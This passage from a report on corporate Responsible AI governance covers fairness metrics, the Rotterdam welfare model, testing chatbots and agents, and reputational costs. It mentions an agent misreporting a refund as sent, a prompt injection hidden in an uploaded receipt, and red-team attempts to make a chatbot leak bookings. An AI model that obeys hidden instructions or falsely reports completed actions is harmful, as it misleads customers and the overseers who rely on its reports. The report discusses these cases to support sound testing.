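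Without these figures, "thousands screened" is hard to interpret. If Accenture refused none of them, its teams may have proposed only sensible uses, or its reviewers may have approved everything without proper scrutiny. Even a count of refusals would not show how strict the review is, because a strict process discourages people from proposing bad ideas. Outsiders would probably learn more from the share of projects that reviewers sent back for changes, which Accenture could publish without naming a client.

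### Uses that never enter the inventory

Every later step depends on someone declaring the system, but employees can now use many AI tools without declaring them. In June, *New study claims most of us are now using unauthorized AI tools* (Hale, 2026) reported that two-thirds of workers used tools their employers had not approved, and that some had put sensitive business and customer information into public AI services. The same month, *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that 66% of office workers admitted to secretly using banned tools. In October, *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* (Hale, 2026) reported that half of workers used unapproved tools every month.

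These figures come from press reports of surveys, and they do not measure quite the same thing. An unapproved tool may be one nobody has asked about, rather than one the company has banned. Respondents may also hide rule-breaking or not know which tools their employer allows. Even if the true share is half the lowest figure, a quarter of workers use AI that their company's inventory probably leaves out.

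At the train company, a customer service employee might paste a complaint into a public chatbot and email the answer to the customer. The answer could contain the same wrong refund rule that the official chatbot's eight steps were meant to prevent, and pasting the complaint could leak personal data. A ban won't be enough if the public tool saves the employee an hour a day. Human Resources Director's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* (2026) links the use of outside tools to training and oversight that have not kept up. An approved alternative and a triage answer within a day or two would probably bring more of this use into the open than a stricter ban.

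### Reviewers who cannot refuse

Even with a formal review process, reviewers can be as powerless as the ethics staff Ali and colleagues interviewed. If the product manager can overrule the reviewer, a sign-off shows that a review took place but not that the product is safe to release. Any appeal against the reviewer's decision should go to someone who isn't responsible for meeting the launch date.

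That person may be hard to find. In a survey covered by Human Resources Director's *Shadow AI governance gap is widest among senior leaders, report finds* (2026), top executives were nearly twice as likely as frontline staff to favour speed over AI security controls. A reviewer who escalates a dispute may therefore send it to someone with less patience for controls than the team that built the product. The train company should at least require its operations director to explain in writing any decision to overrule the reviewer and to send a copy to the audit committee.

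### Models that the company cannot inspect

The train company rents its model, as many companies do. In Accenture's survey, 38% of companies only bought AI models and another 28% both bought and developed them. Just 43% of those acquiring models had robust purchasing safeguards, such as regulatory checks and third-party audits. Accenture's staff have described an organisation that used outside algorithms without understanding how they worked. An independent review later found biases that could have damaged the organisation's brand and put it in breach of regulations.

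A buyer can still test a model from the outside, as the train company's reviewer does with the 500 questions. But the test covers only those questions, and the supplier may replace the model the following week. The contract therefore matters as much as the test. The train company should ask for notice of any change, the right to stay on the approved version while it tests the new one, and help with investigating incidents. A small customer may not get these terms from a large supplier, but it can limit what the model does, for instance by having it pick the relevant paragraph of the policy rather than write its own text.

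### Agents that change after approval

An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as sending emails or making payments, instead of only producing answers. Suppose the train company lets its chatbot issue refunds six months after launch. The model may be the same, but an error now moves money before anyone has read the answer. A customer could also try to trick the agent by hiding instructions in an uploaded receipt. The approval from March covers none of this, and the inventory may still list the system as a chatbot that answers questions.

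An agent can also change in smaller ways that no one thinks to report, such as when an employee connects it to another database or the supplier updates the model. A single review before release is badly suited to catching these changes. The company needs a rule about which changes require another review, and these should include any new power to act. It could also require human approval for refunds above £50, log every payment, and let the duty manager immediately withdraw the agent's access to the payment system.

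There is less evidence on how companies handle this than on unapproved tools. In PwC's Responsible AI survey (2025), one of the main barriers companies faced was turning principles into processes that work at scale. PwC described the more advanced companies as investing in dedicated tools instead of relying on ad hoc processes, because generative AI and then agents had changed their needs so quickly. Accenture's board reviews AI risks each year, including those from agents, but the company's description of its Responsible AI programme mentions no separate controls for agents.

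## The technical pillar: turning principles into tests

The technical pillar produces the results that the operational pillar's reviewers and gates depend on. The techUK summary describes the central challenge as turning ethical principles into "practical, measurable metrics", but it doesn't give an example of one.

### Metric, threshold, action

A metric is a number that two people would calculate the same way from the same data. A threshold is the value at which the company must act, and the action is what it then does. The company should write down all three before the test, because a team that has already seen a gap of 15 points can easily find reasons to set the limit at 20.

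For the bank's loan model, the list might look like this. The thresholds are invented.

| Principle | Metric | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Lowest group's approval rate divided by the highest group's | Below 0.80 | An outside reviewer looks for the cause before release |
| Explainability | Share of rejected test cases that turn into approvals when staff change the factor named in the explanation | Below 95% | The bank stops sending these explanations to customers |
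| Reliability | Gap between predicted and actual repayment, in each large group | Above 3 points | Loan officers decide that group's applications |
| Security | Share of rejected test cases that turn into approvals after a false entry in an unchecked field | Above 1% | Staff verify the field or drop it |
| Drift | Population stability index (explained below) | Above 0.10 | The team repeats all the other tests |

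Thresholds have to allow for chance. The bank's original rule sent the model to a reviewer whenever approval rates for comparable men and women differed by more than two points. Suppose the bank tests 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and in the long run the model approves half of each. Chance alone would produce a gap of more than two points in over a third of such tests. With 10,000 of each, a gap that large would occur in about one in 200 tests. If a small bank keeps the two-point rule, most of the alerts its reviewer gets will be false alarms.

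### A fairness test on 2,000 applicants

Suppose the bank tests its model on 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, and that it somehow knows who would repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 600 | 400 |
| Of these, approved | 450 | 300 |
| Would not repay | 400 | 600 |
| Of these, approved | 50 | 50 |
| Approval rate, all applicants | 50% | 35% |
| Approval rate, those who would repay | 75% | 75% |
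| Approval rate, those who would not | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 90% | 86% |

Statistical parity compares groups' approval rates among all applicants. Here the rates are 50% and 35%, so the lower rate is 70% of the higher. The model therefore fails the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb some American federal agencies use, which says that no group's selection rate should fall below 80% of the highest group's.

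Equal opportunity compares approval rates only among people who would repay. That rate is 75% in both groups, so the model passes this test.

Overall accuracy leads to a third conclusion. The model is correct for 800 people in Group A and 850 in Group B, so judged by accuracy alone, it seems to work better for Group B, the group it approves less often.

The bank can't easily pass the test it failed without doing worse on the one it passed. To reach a ratio of 0.80 by lending more, it has to approve 50 more people in Group B, for a total of 400. If it also keeps the approval rate of good borrowers at 75%, all 50 have to be people who won't repay. That would double the number of defaults in Group B, and a default hurts the borrower as well as the bank. Alternatively, the bank could approve 63 fewer people in Group A. But only 50 of the approved applicants there would default, so it would have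 to turn away at least 13 good borrowers.

### Why the measures conflict

A little algebra shows that the conflict doesn't come from a badly built model. Let r be the share of a group that would repay, g the approval rate among those who would, and b the approval rate among those who would not. The group's overall approval rate is then

r × g + (1 − r) × b

If g and b are the same in both groups, the gap between the two approval rates is (r in Group A − r in Group B) × (g − b). The gap is zero only if the groups repay at the same rate or if g equals b. If g equals b, the model is useless because it approves good and bad borrowers equally often.

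The original impossibility results concern a related conflict, between equal error rates and scores that mean the same thing in every group. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions. The first is calibration, which requires that in each group, about 70% of the people given a 70% chance of repaying do repay. The second is that people who would repay get the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who would not repay also get the same average score in both groups. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a scoring method can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same repayment rate. Meeting them approximately requires coming close to one of those two cases. The proof applies to human judges as much as to software.

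Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reached a similar result with a single equation. In lending terms, with v for the share of approved applicants who repay, it is

b = r/(1 − r) × (1 − v)/v × g

For Group A this gives 0.6/0.4 × 0.1/0.9 × 0.75, or 12.5%, as in the table. Suppose the bank wants 90% of approved applicants in Group B to repay as well, so that an approval means the same thing in both groups. With g still at 75%, b in Group B has to be 0.4/0.6 × 0.1/0.9 × 0.75, or 5.6%. People who would not repay are then more than twice as likely to get a loan if they are in Group A.

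Chouldechova examined a public dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. The tool's developer, Northpointe, replied that defendants rated high-risk reoffended at similar rates regardless of race. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Both findings were true of the same tool, which was possible because these base rates were so far apart.

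A bank can make both its false positive rate and its false negative rate equal across groups. For example, a lottery that approves half of all applicants wrongly rejects half the good borrowers and wrongly approves half the bad ones in every group. A conflict arises once the bank also wants its scores to be calibrated. Practitioners can get this wrong. *AI Fairness* (Bateni, Chan and Eitel-Porter, 2022), in which two Accenture employees and an academic give their own views, says that the two error rates generally cannot both be equal across groups. A company that believed this might abandon a target it could have met.

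### Who chooses, and on what evidence

The proofs rule out some combinations of goals, but they don't help the bank choose among the rest. Bateni and colleagues say people have to decide, and they rank the options. They prefer equal error rates wherever the company has reliable data on outcomes. Their second choice is conditional statistical parity, which compares people with similar qualifications, much as the bank's original rule compared men and women with similar incomes and debts. Plain statistical parity is their last resort, because even a perfect model would fail it when the groups' qualifications differ. They also call the four-fifths cut-off arbitrary.

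Their ranking is sensible if the bank accepts applicants' present circumstances as the starting point. Someone who doesn't will object that Group B may repay less often because employers have underpaid its members for decades. Even with equal error rates, the bank's lending would reflect that underpayment, and the gap in approval rates might be the only sign of it. Bateni and colleagues would keep the model neutral, then let the company adjust its results and record each adjustment. This at least makes the choice visible, although the law in many places limits adjustments based on race or sex.

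The executive responsible for lending policy should make this choice, not a data scientist alone, because it determines who gets loans and how many defaults the bank will accept. The data scientist can supply the table above and the cost of each option, a lawyer can say which options are legal, and people from both groups can say which errors harm them most.

The executive will also have to decide with less information than the table contains. The bank can calculate both approval rates and, eventually, the share of approved applicants who repay, but it can't observe the 75% because it never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

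Bateni and colleagues show how this gap in the data can mislead even an unprejudiced organisation. In their invented example, a university knows little about foreign applications, so it admits more weak foreign students and rejects more strong ones. Seeing only the results of those it admitted, it concludes that foreign applicants are worse and rejects more of them, including good ones. Its records contain nothing that would correct the mistake.

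One remedy is to lend to a random sample of the people the model rejects. A 10% sample would be 50 people in Group A and 65 in Group B. On the figures above, about 15 people in Group A and 10 in Group B would repay, so the bank could estimate that it had been turning away 150 good borrowers in Group A and 100 in Group B. The other 90 or so would default. The bank could limit its losses by making these loans small, but it would still lose some money, and samples this size would give only a rough estimate.

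### Explanations that might be wrong

The loan model's explanation for a rejection might be that the applicant's debts are too high. Staff can test the explanation by lowering the debts in a copy of the application and running the model again. If the model still rejects the application, the explanation was false or left something out. Repeating the check on a few hundred cases gives the explainability metric in the first table.

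A model's inputs are often correlated, as age and length of credit history are, and tools that estimate how much each input contributed to a decision may have more than one defensible way to separate their effects. Two tools can therefore give different reasons for the same rejection. The bank can also test whether changing one input would have changed the outcome. This test gives a definite answer, but the change may produce an impossible applicant, such as a 22-year-old with 20 years of credit history.

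An accurate explanation can also reveal that a model relied on a poor reason. Bateni and colleagues note that a short credit history is a bad sign in someone who has lived in a country all their life, but in a recent immigrant it may only reflect when they arrived. Telling the immigrant "Your credit history is too short" would accurately explain the model's decision but give a misleading picture of the person. They suggest adding years of residence to the model, which could make it more accurate and less biased.

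Staff can ask a language model to explain its answer, and the explanation is usually fluent. But it is also generated text, and may have little to do with how the model produced the answer. Changing the input is again the safer check. If a chatbot says it refused a refund because the ticket was non-refundable, staff can submit the same request with a refundable ticket and see whether the chatbot still refuses.

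Explanations can conflict with other principles too. Accenture warned in its 2021 letter to NIST that publishing details of the training data and the algorithm could weaken privacy and help attackers copy a model. A reasonable compromise is to give the customer the reason for the decision and let an auditor inspect the rest under a confidentiality agreement.

### Reliability, security and drift

Reuel and colleagues define a reliable system as one that works for all relevant groups, withstands attacks, and has a fallback for when it fails. One measure in their survey is uncertainty quantification, which means estimating how confident to be in each of the model's predictions. The bank could use these estimates to send applicants near the cut-off to a loan officer. That only helps if the estimates are accurate, so the team compares predicted with actual repayment. If the model gives 500 people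 a 90% chance of repaying and only 400 (80%) do, its estimates for that group are ten percentage points too high.

Security tests assume that somebody is trying to fool the model. Suppose people claim online that applicants who enter "home improvements" as the purpose of a loan are approved more often than those who enter "paying off debts". The team can take 1,000 rejected applications, change only that field, and count the new approvals. If there are 60, those applicants could have got a loan by lying about its purpose, which the bank never checks.

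Drift is change over time in a model's data or results. A common measure in lending is the population stability index, or PSI, which compares the applicants the bank gets now with those it had when it tested the model. The team divides applicants into bands and adds up, over all the bands,

(share now − share before) × ln(share now ÷ share before)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose applicants with low, middle and high incomes once made up 20%, 50% and 30% of the total, and now make up 40%, 40% and 20%.

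| Income band | Before | Now | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 × ln(2.00) = 0.139 |
| Middle | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 × ln(0.80) = 0.022 |
| High | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 × ln(0.67) = 0.041 |
| Total | | | 0.20 |

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.10 needs no action and one above 0.25 indicates a large shift. Under the bank's own rule, the team repeats the other tests at a PSI of 0.20.

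The index only measures changes in who applies. If a large local employer starts cutting hours, applicants may report the same incomes as before but repay less often, and the PSI will stay near zero. The bank would notice this from missed payments, but those can take months to appear, so it needs to track both. It should also recalculate the fairness ratio, since a change in the mix of applicants can change the ratio even when the model stays the same.

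### Chatbots and agents

A loan model gives one of two answers, and the bank eventually learns whether many of those answers were right. The train company's chatbot can word a correct answer in thousands of ways, so the team has to write down what counts as correct. For a refund question, an answer might pass if it states the right deadline and fee and promises nothing else. The team should also ask each question several times, because the chatbot's answer may vary.

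Even if the chatbot answers 500 refund questions without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. With 4,000 customers asking about refunds each month, that would be about 24 wrong answers a month. The rate could be higher still if the test questions don't resemble what customers ask. Questions from a public test set are a poor choice, because the model may have seen the answers in training.

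Companies often use a second language model to grade the answers because people are slow and expensive. The grader also needs to be tested. Suppose 10 of the 500 answers are wrong, and the grader catches eight of them but wrongly flags 5% of the correct ones. It will flag about 33 answers, so the dashboard will show an error rate of 6.6% when the true rate is 2%. An employee who reads the flagged answers will find the eight real errors, but not the two the grader missed. Somebody has to read a sample of the answers it passed to estimate how many errors it misses.

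Red teaming looks for rarer failures that a sample of ordinary questions can miss. Testers try to make the chatbot reveal another customer's booking or promise a refund the company doesn't owe. This produces a list of successful attacks rather than an error rate. The length of the list depends on how skilled the testers were and how long they had, so an empty list after one afternoon is weak evidence that the chatbot is safe. The list is most useful later, when the team can rerun every attack each time the supplier changes the model.

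When a team tests an AI agent, it has to check what the agent did as well as what the agent wrote. Before release, the team should run the agent on a copy of the payment system with no real money in it and check the final balances, because the agent's message "Your refund is on its way" may be false. Small error rates also add up over many steps. If a refund takes ten steps and the agent gets each one right 98% of the time, it will make a mistake in about 18% of refunds, assuming the errors are independent and nothing catches them.

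Tests before release can't cover everything customers will type, so more of the checking has to happen afterwards, through logs. A useful log contains the model version, the instructions the model had, the documents it retrieved, every action it took and the final answer. Without the retrieved documents, staff often can't tell whether the model misread the refund policy or retrieved an old copy of it. These logs contain a lot of personal data, so the company also has to limit who can read them and decide when to delete them.

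### The Rotterdam welfare model

Outsiders rarely get to run such tests on a system that has affected people. One exception is a model that Rotterdam used to decide which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. According to *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025), the city hired Accenture to develop it, with the promise of "a truly data-driven approach". The city began using it several years before Accenture published its four pillars, so the case shows what technical tests can reveal, but not how well the four-pillar model works.

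Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, examined the system and published its findings with the magazine WIRED in March 2023. It had sent more than 100 freedom of information requests in a dozen countries (Lighthouse Reports, 2023). Rotterdam was the only city to hand over the model. The city refused to release the training data, but sent charts of it in a file whose source code turned out to contain the individual records, without names.

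Braun, Constantaras and colleagues describe the model in *Suspicion Machines Methodology*. It took 315 facts about a person, including age, gender, language skills, neighbourhood and caseworkers' comments on appearance. It passed them through 500 decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it, and produced a risk score between 0 and 1. The city had about 30,000 welfare recipients and investigated roughly the 1,000 with the highest scores each year. Some had to show bank statements, and others had home visits in which investigators reportedly counted the toothbrushes.

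The journalists first compared the scores of actual groups, such as parents and non-parents, which is again a test of statistical parity. Then they made two copies of the data, set everyone in one copy to male and everyone in the other to female, and scored both, so any difference between the two sets of scores had to come from gender alone.

With only gender changed, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to receive one of the highest scores. When the journalists gave everyone poor Dutch, the model flagged 2.22 times as many people as when everyone had good Dutch. Parents were overrepresented among the highest scores by a factor of 1.7, but having one child accounted for only a factor of 1.09 by itself. The rest came from other characteristics that tend to go with being a parent. Combining characteristics produced the largest gap, with the model over five times as likely to flag a migrant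 mother as a single Dutch man.

These figures can't show whether the model was wrong about any group. The journalists couldn't compare error rates because they didn't have the records of who had committed fraud. Braun and colleagues acknowledge this and add that past investigators may have looked harder at some groups and so found more fraud there. The journalists also tested only the version from 2020 and 2021. Rotterdam retrained the model every year, and about 70% of the variables were the same as in 2017 and 2018, so the results don't show how Accenture's original version would have scored people.

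There is stronger evidence that the model performed poorly. Age was its most important input, but the training data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have included about 880. The city's evaluation found the model 50% better than picking people at random. Random checks found some irregularity in about 21% of cases, so if the model improved on that rate by 50%, around 68 of every 100 people it flagged had done nothing wrong. Margaret Mitchell, a former Google ethics researcher, reviewed the performance data and called the model "essentially random guessing".

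The city could have found some of this much earlier. Its code included a script to check whether the model flagged people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status too often. No procedure required anyone to run the script, the internal handbook did not mention it, and Rotterdam confirmed that nobody had used it.

Rotterdam told the journalists that their overall findings were valid and that its own later tests had reached similar conclusions. It had changed the variables four times before suspending the model in 2021, and it acknowledged that using language skills as a stand-in for migrant background was unacceptable. Van Schie and colleagues write that the city discontinued the model in 2023, after the investigation, but the entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Re-examining benefit recipients*, gives February 2022 as the end date. According to the entry,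 the city gave up on a replacement because it couldn't rule out bias linked to origin. The entry also states that the model did not process age, which is hard to reconcile with the city's own finding that age mattered most.

Van Schie and colleagues argue that anyone who knew the history of Dutch welfare policy should have seen the problem without running the model, because so many of its inputs concerned language, family and past relationships. They are probably right that reading the list of inputs would have raised the alarm before launch. But it would not have shown the difference between the 1.09 and the 1.7, or that gender mattered less than Dutch language skills, and the city would have needed those results to decide what to remove.

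Even with better numbers, the city would still have had to decide what to do with the scores. Accenture told NIST that bias in a model doesn't determine whether people use it fairly, and that refusing to use a biased model may itself be unethical if the alternative performs worse. Rotterdam said it wanted to catch changes in people's circumstances early, before they ran up large debts to the city. It could have used the same scores to decide who got a reminder letter or help with the forms, and a high score would then have done little harm. Even if the model had passed the parity tests by flagging men and women, and parents and non-parents, at identical rates, the city would still have sent investigators to count the toothbrushes of people who had done nothing wrong.

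## The reputational pillar: stated values, public trust and the cost of failure

Under the reputational pillar, an organisation decides in advance what it will tell the public about its AI. Accenture's definition mentions a mission, company values and ethical limits. To put the pillar into practice, a company also has to tell customers how it uses AI and plan what to say when a system fails. In Rotterdam, outsiders learned how the city's model scored people only because journalists asked for the model.

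### What the company says, and when

Accenture's staff advise companies to start from values they already hold. A chemicals manufacturer that puts safety first in its factories would also put it first in its AI principles. The train company's mission might be that passengers can rely on what it tells them. This commitment is narrower than a promise to use AI ethically, and the refund team can tell when the company has broken it.

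The train company can also publish its limits on AI use. If its ethics board forbids using customers' messages to predict who would accept a smaller refund, for example, the company can make that rule public. A later manager could still drop the rule, but people outside the company could see that it had changed.

Disclosure to customers can be as simple as a line telling them they are talking to a chatbot and how to reach a person. Accenture's *Thrive with responsible AI* (2024), written with Amazon Web Services, gives the more technical example of Adobe's Content Credentials, which indicate whether a person or an AI created an image.

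The incident plan specifies who speaks and how soon. If the chatbot gives 80 customers the wrong refund deadline, the first statement should include the right deadline and how to claim. The company's lawyer may object that an admission helps claimants. Air Canada took that legal risk when it admitted that its chatbot's words were misleading, but it then refused to pay and so did not earn the goodwill of a refund. Companies can also study how the public reacted to other firms' failures. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) analysed 962 AI incidents and 4,743 related reports, partly to learn what response people expect.

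### From promise to profit

Accenture argues that Responsible AI builds trust, trust leads more people to use AI, and wider use leads to innovation and then revenue. The pillar could also help because managers who fear a scandal have a reason to fund tests, reviewers and training.

The evidence that public commitments build trust is mostly opinion. In the survey behind Accenture's argument, 79% of companies believed that communicating their Responsible AI efforts would significantly improve how people see their brand, and 82% expected it to improve employees' trust. But the respondents were executives, not customers or ordinary staff. The report is also inconsistent about what its 25% figure means. One page gives it as the share of organisations that expect greater customer loyalty and satisfaction, and another gives it as the size of the increase that companies expect.

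The train company could test this step itself by showing half of its website's visitors a short account of how it checks the chatbot, showing the other half nothing, and comparing how many in each group use the chatbot. The notice might reduce use by reminding people that chatbots make mistakes. Lower use would be good for passengers if the chatbot really is unreliable.

Some first-hand testimony suggests that a lack of trust holds companies back. According to WashingtonExec, Chowdhury said in 2019 that clients often started with an ambitious AI project and then scaled it down for fear of something like extreme discrimination. These clients doubted their own systems, though, so a good fairness test would probably reassure them more than a mission statement.

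Accenture supports the last step, from wider use to revenue, with success stories. It credits responsible AI with helping Mastercard stop $20 billion of fraud, but doesn't show how much less a good fraud detector would have stopped with weaker governance. Accenture also writes that its own compliance programme contributed to 800% growth in its generative AI revenue in one year. Demand for generative AI was rising fast at the time, so the programme may have contributed a lot or almost nothing.

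Fear of scandal has better support. Some practitioners in the 2019 interviews got attention in meetings by asking what would happen if ProPublica found out. Company filings seem to show the same fear spreading. Vien (2025) reported in *A whopping 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI* that these large American companies worried most about their reputations. Only 12% had listed AI as a material risk two years earlier. But Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2025), lawyers who advise on such filings, caution that companies write them defensively and often copy their peers. When Accenture asked executives in 2024 which of 13 AI risks concerned their company, brand damage came eleventh, at 26%.

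### The 18% and the 24%

In Accenture's 2024 survey, executives estimated that AI-related revenue would rise by 18% on average once a company became a "pioneer", the highest maturity stage. None of the companies surveyed had reached that stage overall, so the executives were predicting something they had not experienced. AI-related revenue comes only from AI-enabled products and services. If these make up a tenth of a company's sales, an 18% rise adds 1.8% to the total, before the cost of the Responsible AI work.

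The same executives estimated that one major AI incident would wipe out 24% of their company's market value. Accenture's main report describes this as an estimate. *Rethinking Responsible AI*, the Asia-Pacific version, puts the figure at 27% and is less careful, saying the survey "found" that an incident could do this.

The later survey with Amazon Web Services produced an even higher estimate, a 31% loss of enterprise value (roughly, the value of a company's shares plus its net debt). In the same report, 45% of organisations put the chance of a major incident in the next 12 months at more than one in four. If they were right, at least 112 of every 1,000 such companies would have a major incident each year, and about twice a week one of them would lose nearly a third of its value. Losses on that scale would be hard to miss, so the executives were probably overestimating the frequency, the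 damage or both.

### Nearly three times the return

The threefold return comes from *AI: Built to Scale*, an earlier Accenture report based on a survey of 1,500 executives. Companies running isolated pilot projects reported an average return of 32% on their AI investments, while "Strategic Scalers" reported 86%. The Strategic Scalers had a clear AI strategy, senior backing and large mixed teams. They were also 1.7 times as likely to ensure that employees understood and implemented responsible AI, but this was one of many differences between the two groups.

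In the report, only companies in the third, more advanced group have a "responsible AI framework", and they make up fewer than 5% of companies. The threefold figure doesn't involve that group. The techUK summary of the four-pillar model tied that figure to Responsible AI only later.

A worse problem is that the comparison may be circular. According to the report, companies "identified as Strategic Scalers" have a return of 70% or higher, but the wording doesn't make clear whether Accenture used that return to choose the group. If it did, the group would have the higher return even if the whole difference among the 1,500 companies was luck.

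### What happens to share prices

Some costs of an AI failure are easy to count. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) lists fines, compensation, legal fees and lost market share, and mentions a California law firm fined $31,000 over a filing with invented citations. Damage to reputation is harder to measure, so researchers look at share prices.

In an event study, they first estimate how a company's shares normally move with the market, then calculate

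abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

where a and b come from the period before the news. Suppose a is zero and b is 1.2, and the market falls 1% on the day a chatbot scandal breaks. The shares should fall 1.2%. If they fall 4%, the abnormal return is −2.8%, and researchers attribute it to the scandal. Adding up several days gives the cumulative abnormal return.

*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) applied this method to 120 AI service failures at listed companies. The failures reduced the companies' value, with larger falls at small firms and in more recent years. Accuracy failures reduced value most, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness. This supports the claim that investors punish AI failures, but suggests that a company guided by its share price would give fairness the lowest priority.

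A much smaller study gives only weak support to the executives' guess. Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024), in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, found an average abnormal loss of 21.04% across just five firms. One fall of 80% and four of about 6% would give about the same average, and a firm that loses 80% of its value in a few days usually has other problems. Event studies of cyberattacks, which cover many more cases, tend to find average falls nearer 1% than 20%.

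Even large samples can mislead. *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026), from the economics consultancy Brattle, uses the chipmakers Intel and AMD as an example. If bad news about Intel lifts AMD's shares, an industry index that includes AMD rises too, and Intel's fall looks larger by comparison. If the news lowers share prices across the industry, Intel's fall looks too small.

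Investors also seem to distinguish between kinds of AI risk. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) used 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles to measure companies' exposure to different AI risks. It found that at least one kind of exposure affected share returns, but not all kinds did.

Whether a major incident costs 1% or 24% of a company's value matters when the company sets its budget. Suppose a company worth £1 billion can cut its yearly chance of a major incident from 4% to 2%. If an incident costs 24% of its value, the reduction is worth £4.8 million a year. If an incident costs 1%, it is worth £200,000. A finance director who believes the higher figure has a good reason to fund the other three pillars generously, but might pay for only a couple of reviewers if they believed the lower one.

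A company can't quickly learn its risk of a major incident from its own experience because success, as Chowdhury pointed out, means that nothing happens. The chance of getting through ten years without a major incident is 66% if the yearly risk is 4% and 82% if it is 2%, so a decade without one is likely either way. Counting the serious faults that staff catch before release gives faster feedback, though a team that needs to justify its budget may start calling trivial faults serious.

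### Harms that cost the company nothing

Concern for reputation only protects people when the harm to them is discovered. Chowdhury warned at the same 2019 event that people often won't know an AI system has discriminated against them, because they can't see the data or how the system reached its decision. A rejected applicant at the bank sees only their own letter, not the approval rates for Groups A and B. Other people know they have been harmed but have no market power, such as Rotterdam's welfare recipients, who could not realistically switch to another city for benefits.

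*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether companies overlook such harms when they write to investors. US law requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and companies can be liable for misstatements. The paper compared 1,901 AI incidents with the filings the companies involved made before and after each one.

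Two of the incidents involved Google's parent company, Alphabet, in November 2024. Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Alphabet's filings both before and after the incidents covered the type of risk involved in the chatbot case, but not the type involved in the search case.

The same pattern held across companies. Filings covered the risk type in 67% of system failures, such as false answers and security flaws, but in 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and concentrated power. Even when filings disclosed a risk of system failure, they mostly named only the company as the party that could be harmed.

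Language models did most of the labelling, though they agreed closely with a human checker. A more serious limitation is that Allmendinger and colleagues could see what companies disclosed but not what the incidents cost them. Some of the harms missing from the disclosures may have been expensive for the companies. The researchers think it more likely that these harms cost the companies little, because harms to the public at large rarely give any one person a legal claim.

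Companies can start to take a neglected harm more seriously. Before 2024, their filings missed the risk type in 85% of incidents in which discrimination or toxic content demeaned a group. Since then, they have missed it in only 3%. ChatGPT's release and new European rules came at around the same time, and the data cannot separate their effects. For harms to society, however, filings still missed the risk type in 96% of incidents.

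### Ethics washing and enforceable promises

If a company can gain a good reputation by appearing responsible, it can save money by improving only the appearance. This is called ethics washing, and it doesn't require anyone to lie. For example, a bank's communications staff could sincerely publish a promise of fair lending in a month when nobody had run a fairness test.

Ethics washing is hard to prove from outside a company. Alphabet's AI principles committed it to AI that would "be socially beneficial", but its filings did not disclose the relevant type of risk before any of the company's harms to society in the study. That omission alone is not ethics washing, because the filings exist to inform investors. To prove ethics washing, an outsider would need to know what Alphabet did internally about those harms.

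Regulators have had more success with "AI washing", in which a company misrepresents its use of AI. Oxford Economics notes that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has taken steps to punish it. In March 2024, for example, the SEC announced penalties totalling $400,000 against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia had claimed that its AI used clients' data to help choose investments, but it did not have that capability.

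A company can also mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical after it has happened. Allmendinger and colleagues cite Facebook, which agreed in 2019 to pay $100 million over how it had described the risk that others would misuse its users' data.

These cases support the best reply to the charge of ethics washing, that a public promise gives outsiders something to enforce. Moffatt did this on a small scale when he held Air Canada to what its website had told him. But in each case the company had said something that others could check against the facts. A regulator could easily show that a bank had released a model with a five-point gap after promising to block anything above two, but would struggle to show that it had broken a promise to "treat customers fairly". Because the vague promise is harder to enforce, the bank's lawyer will prefer it, and customers have good reason to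 want the precise one.

The SEC could make such checks easier. It has no disclosure rules specific to AI, according to *The Impact of AI on Corporate Risk Reporting* (2026), an article in the law firm newsletter The Pomerantz Monitor. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) calls for the SEC to define which AI incidents companies must report, as it did for cybersecurity in 2023. Its examples include major outages, and errors that require a company to compensate or otherwise help many customers. The train company's wrong refund answers might qualify if enough passengers lost money. The Turkish news outlets' case probably would not, because Google's search had not broken down and the outlets were not asking for a refund.

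## Maturity stages: how companies are scored and where they stand

Outsiders can rarely check what a company does with its AI, so most figures on the spread of Responsible AI come from surveys in which executives rate their own companies. In early 2024, Accenture and Stanford ran the survey closest to the four-pillar model. Its results appeared on two scales, with four stages in Accenture's report and five levels in the academic paper.

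### Accenture's four stages

Accenture named its stages principles, programme, practice and pioneer. A company at the principles stage has written principles and some rules about data, but reviews its AI projects for risk only occasionally. At the programme stage it has a strategy, a method for assessing risks and a design for monitoring, but few tools to carry them out. At the practice stage it applies all this across the company, with regular audits, standard tests, continuous monitoring and a training academy. A pioneer also looks for risks before they cause trouble, helps shape new standards, and works with suppliers, regulators and the communities its AI affects.

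The bank with the loan model reaches the programme stage when it has set its two-point rule and named a reviewer, even if the data scientists still run the test by hand and sometimes forget to. At the practice stage, software runs the test on every model before release and again each quarter. At the pioneer stage, the bank would also test for faults that no regulator has asked about and share its methods with other banks.

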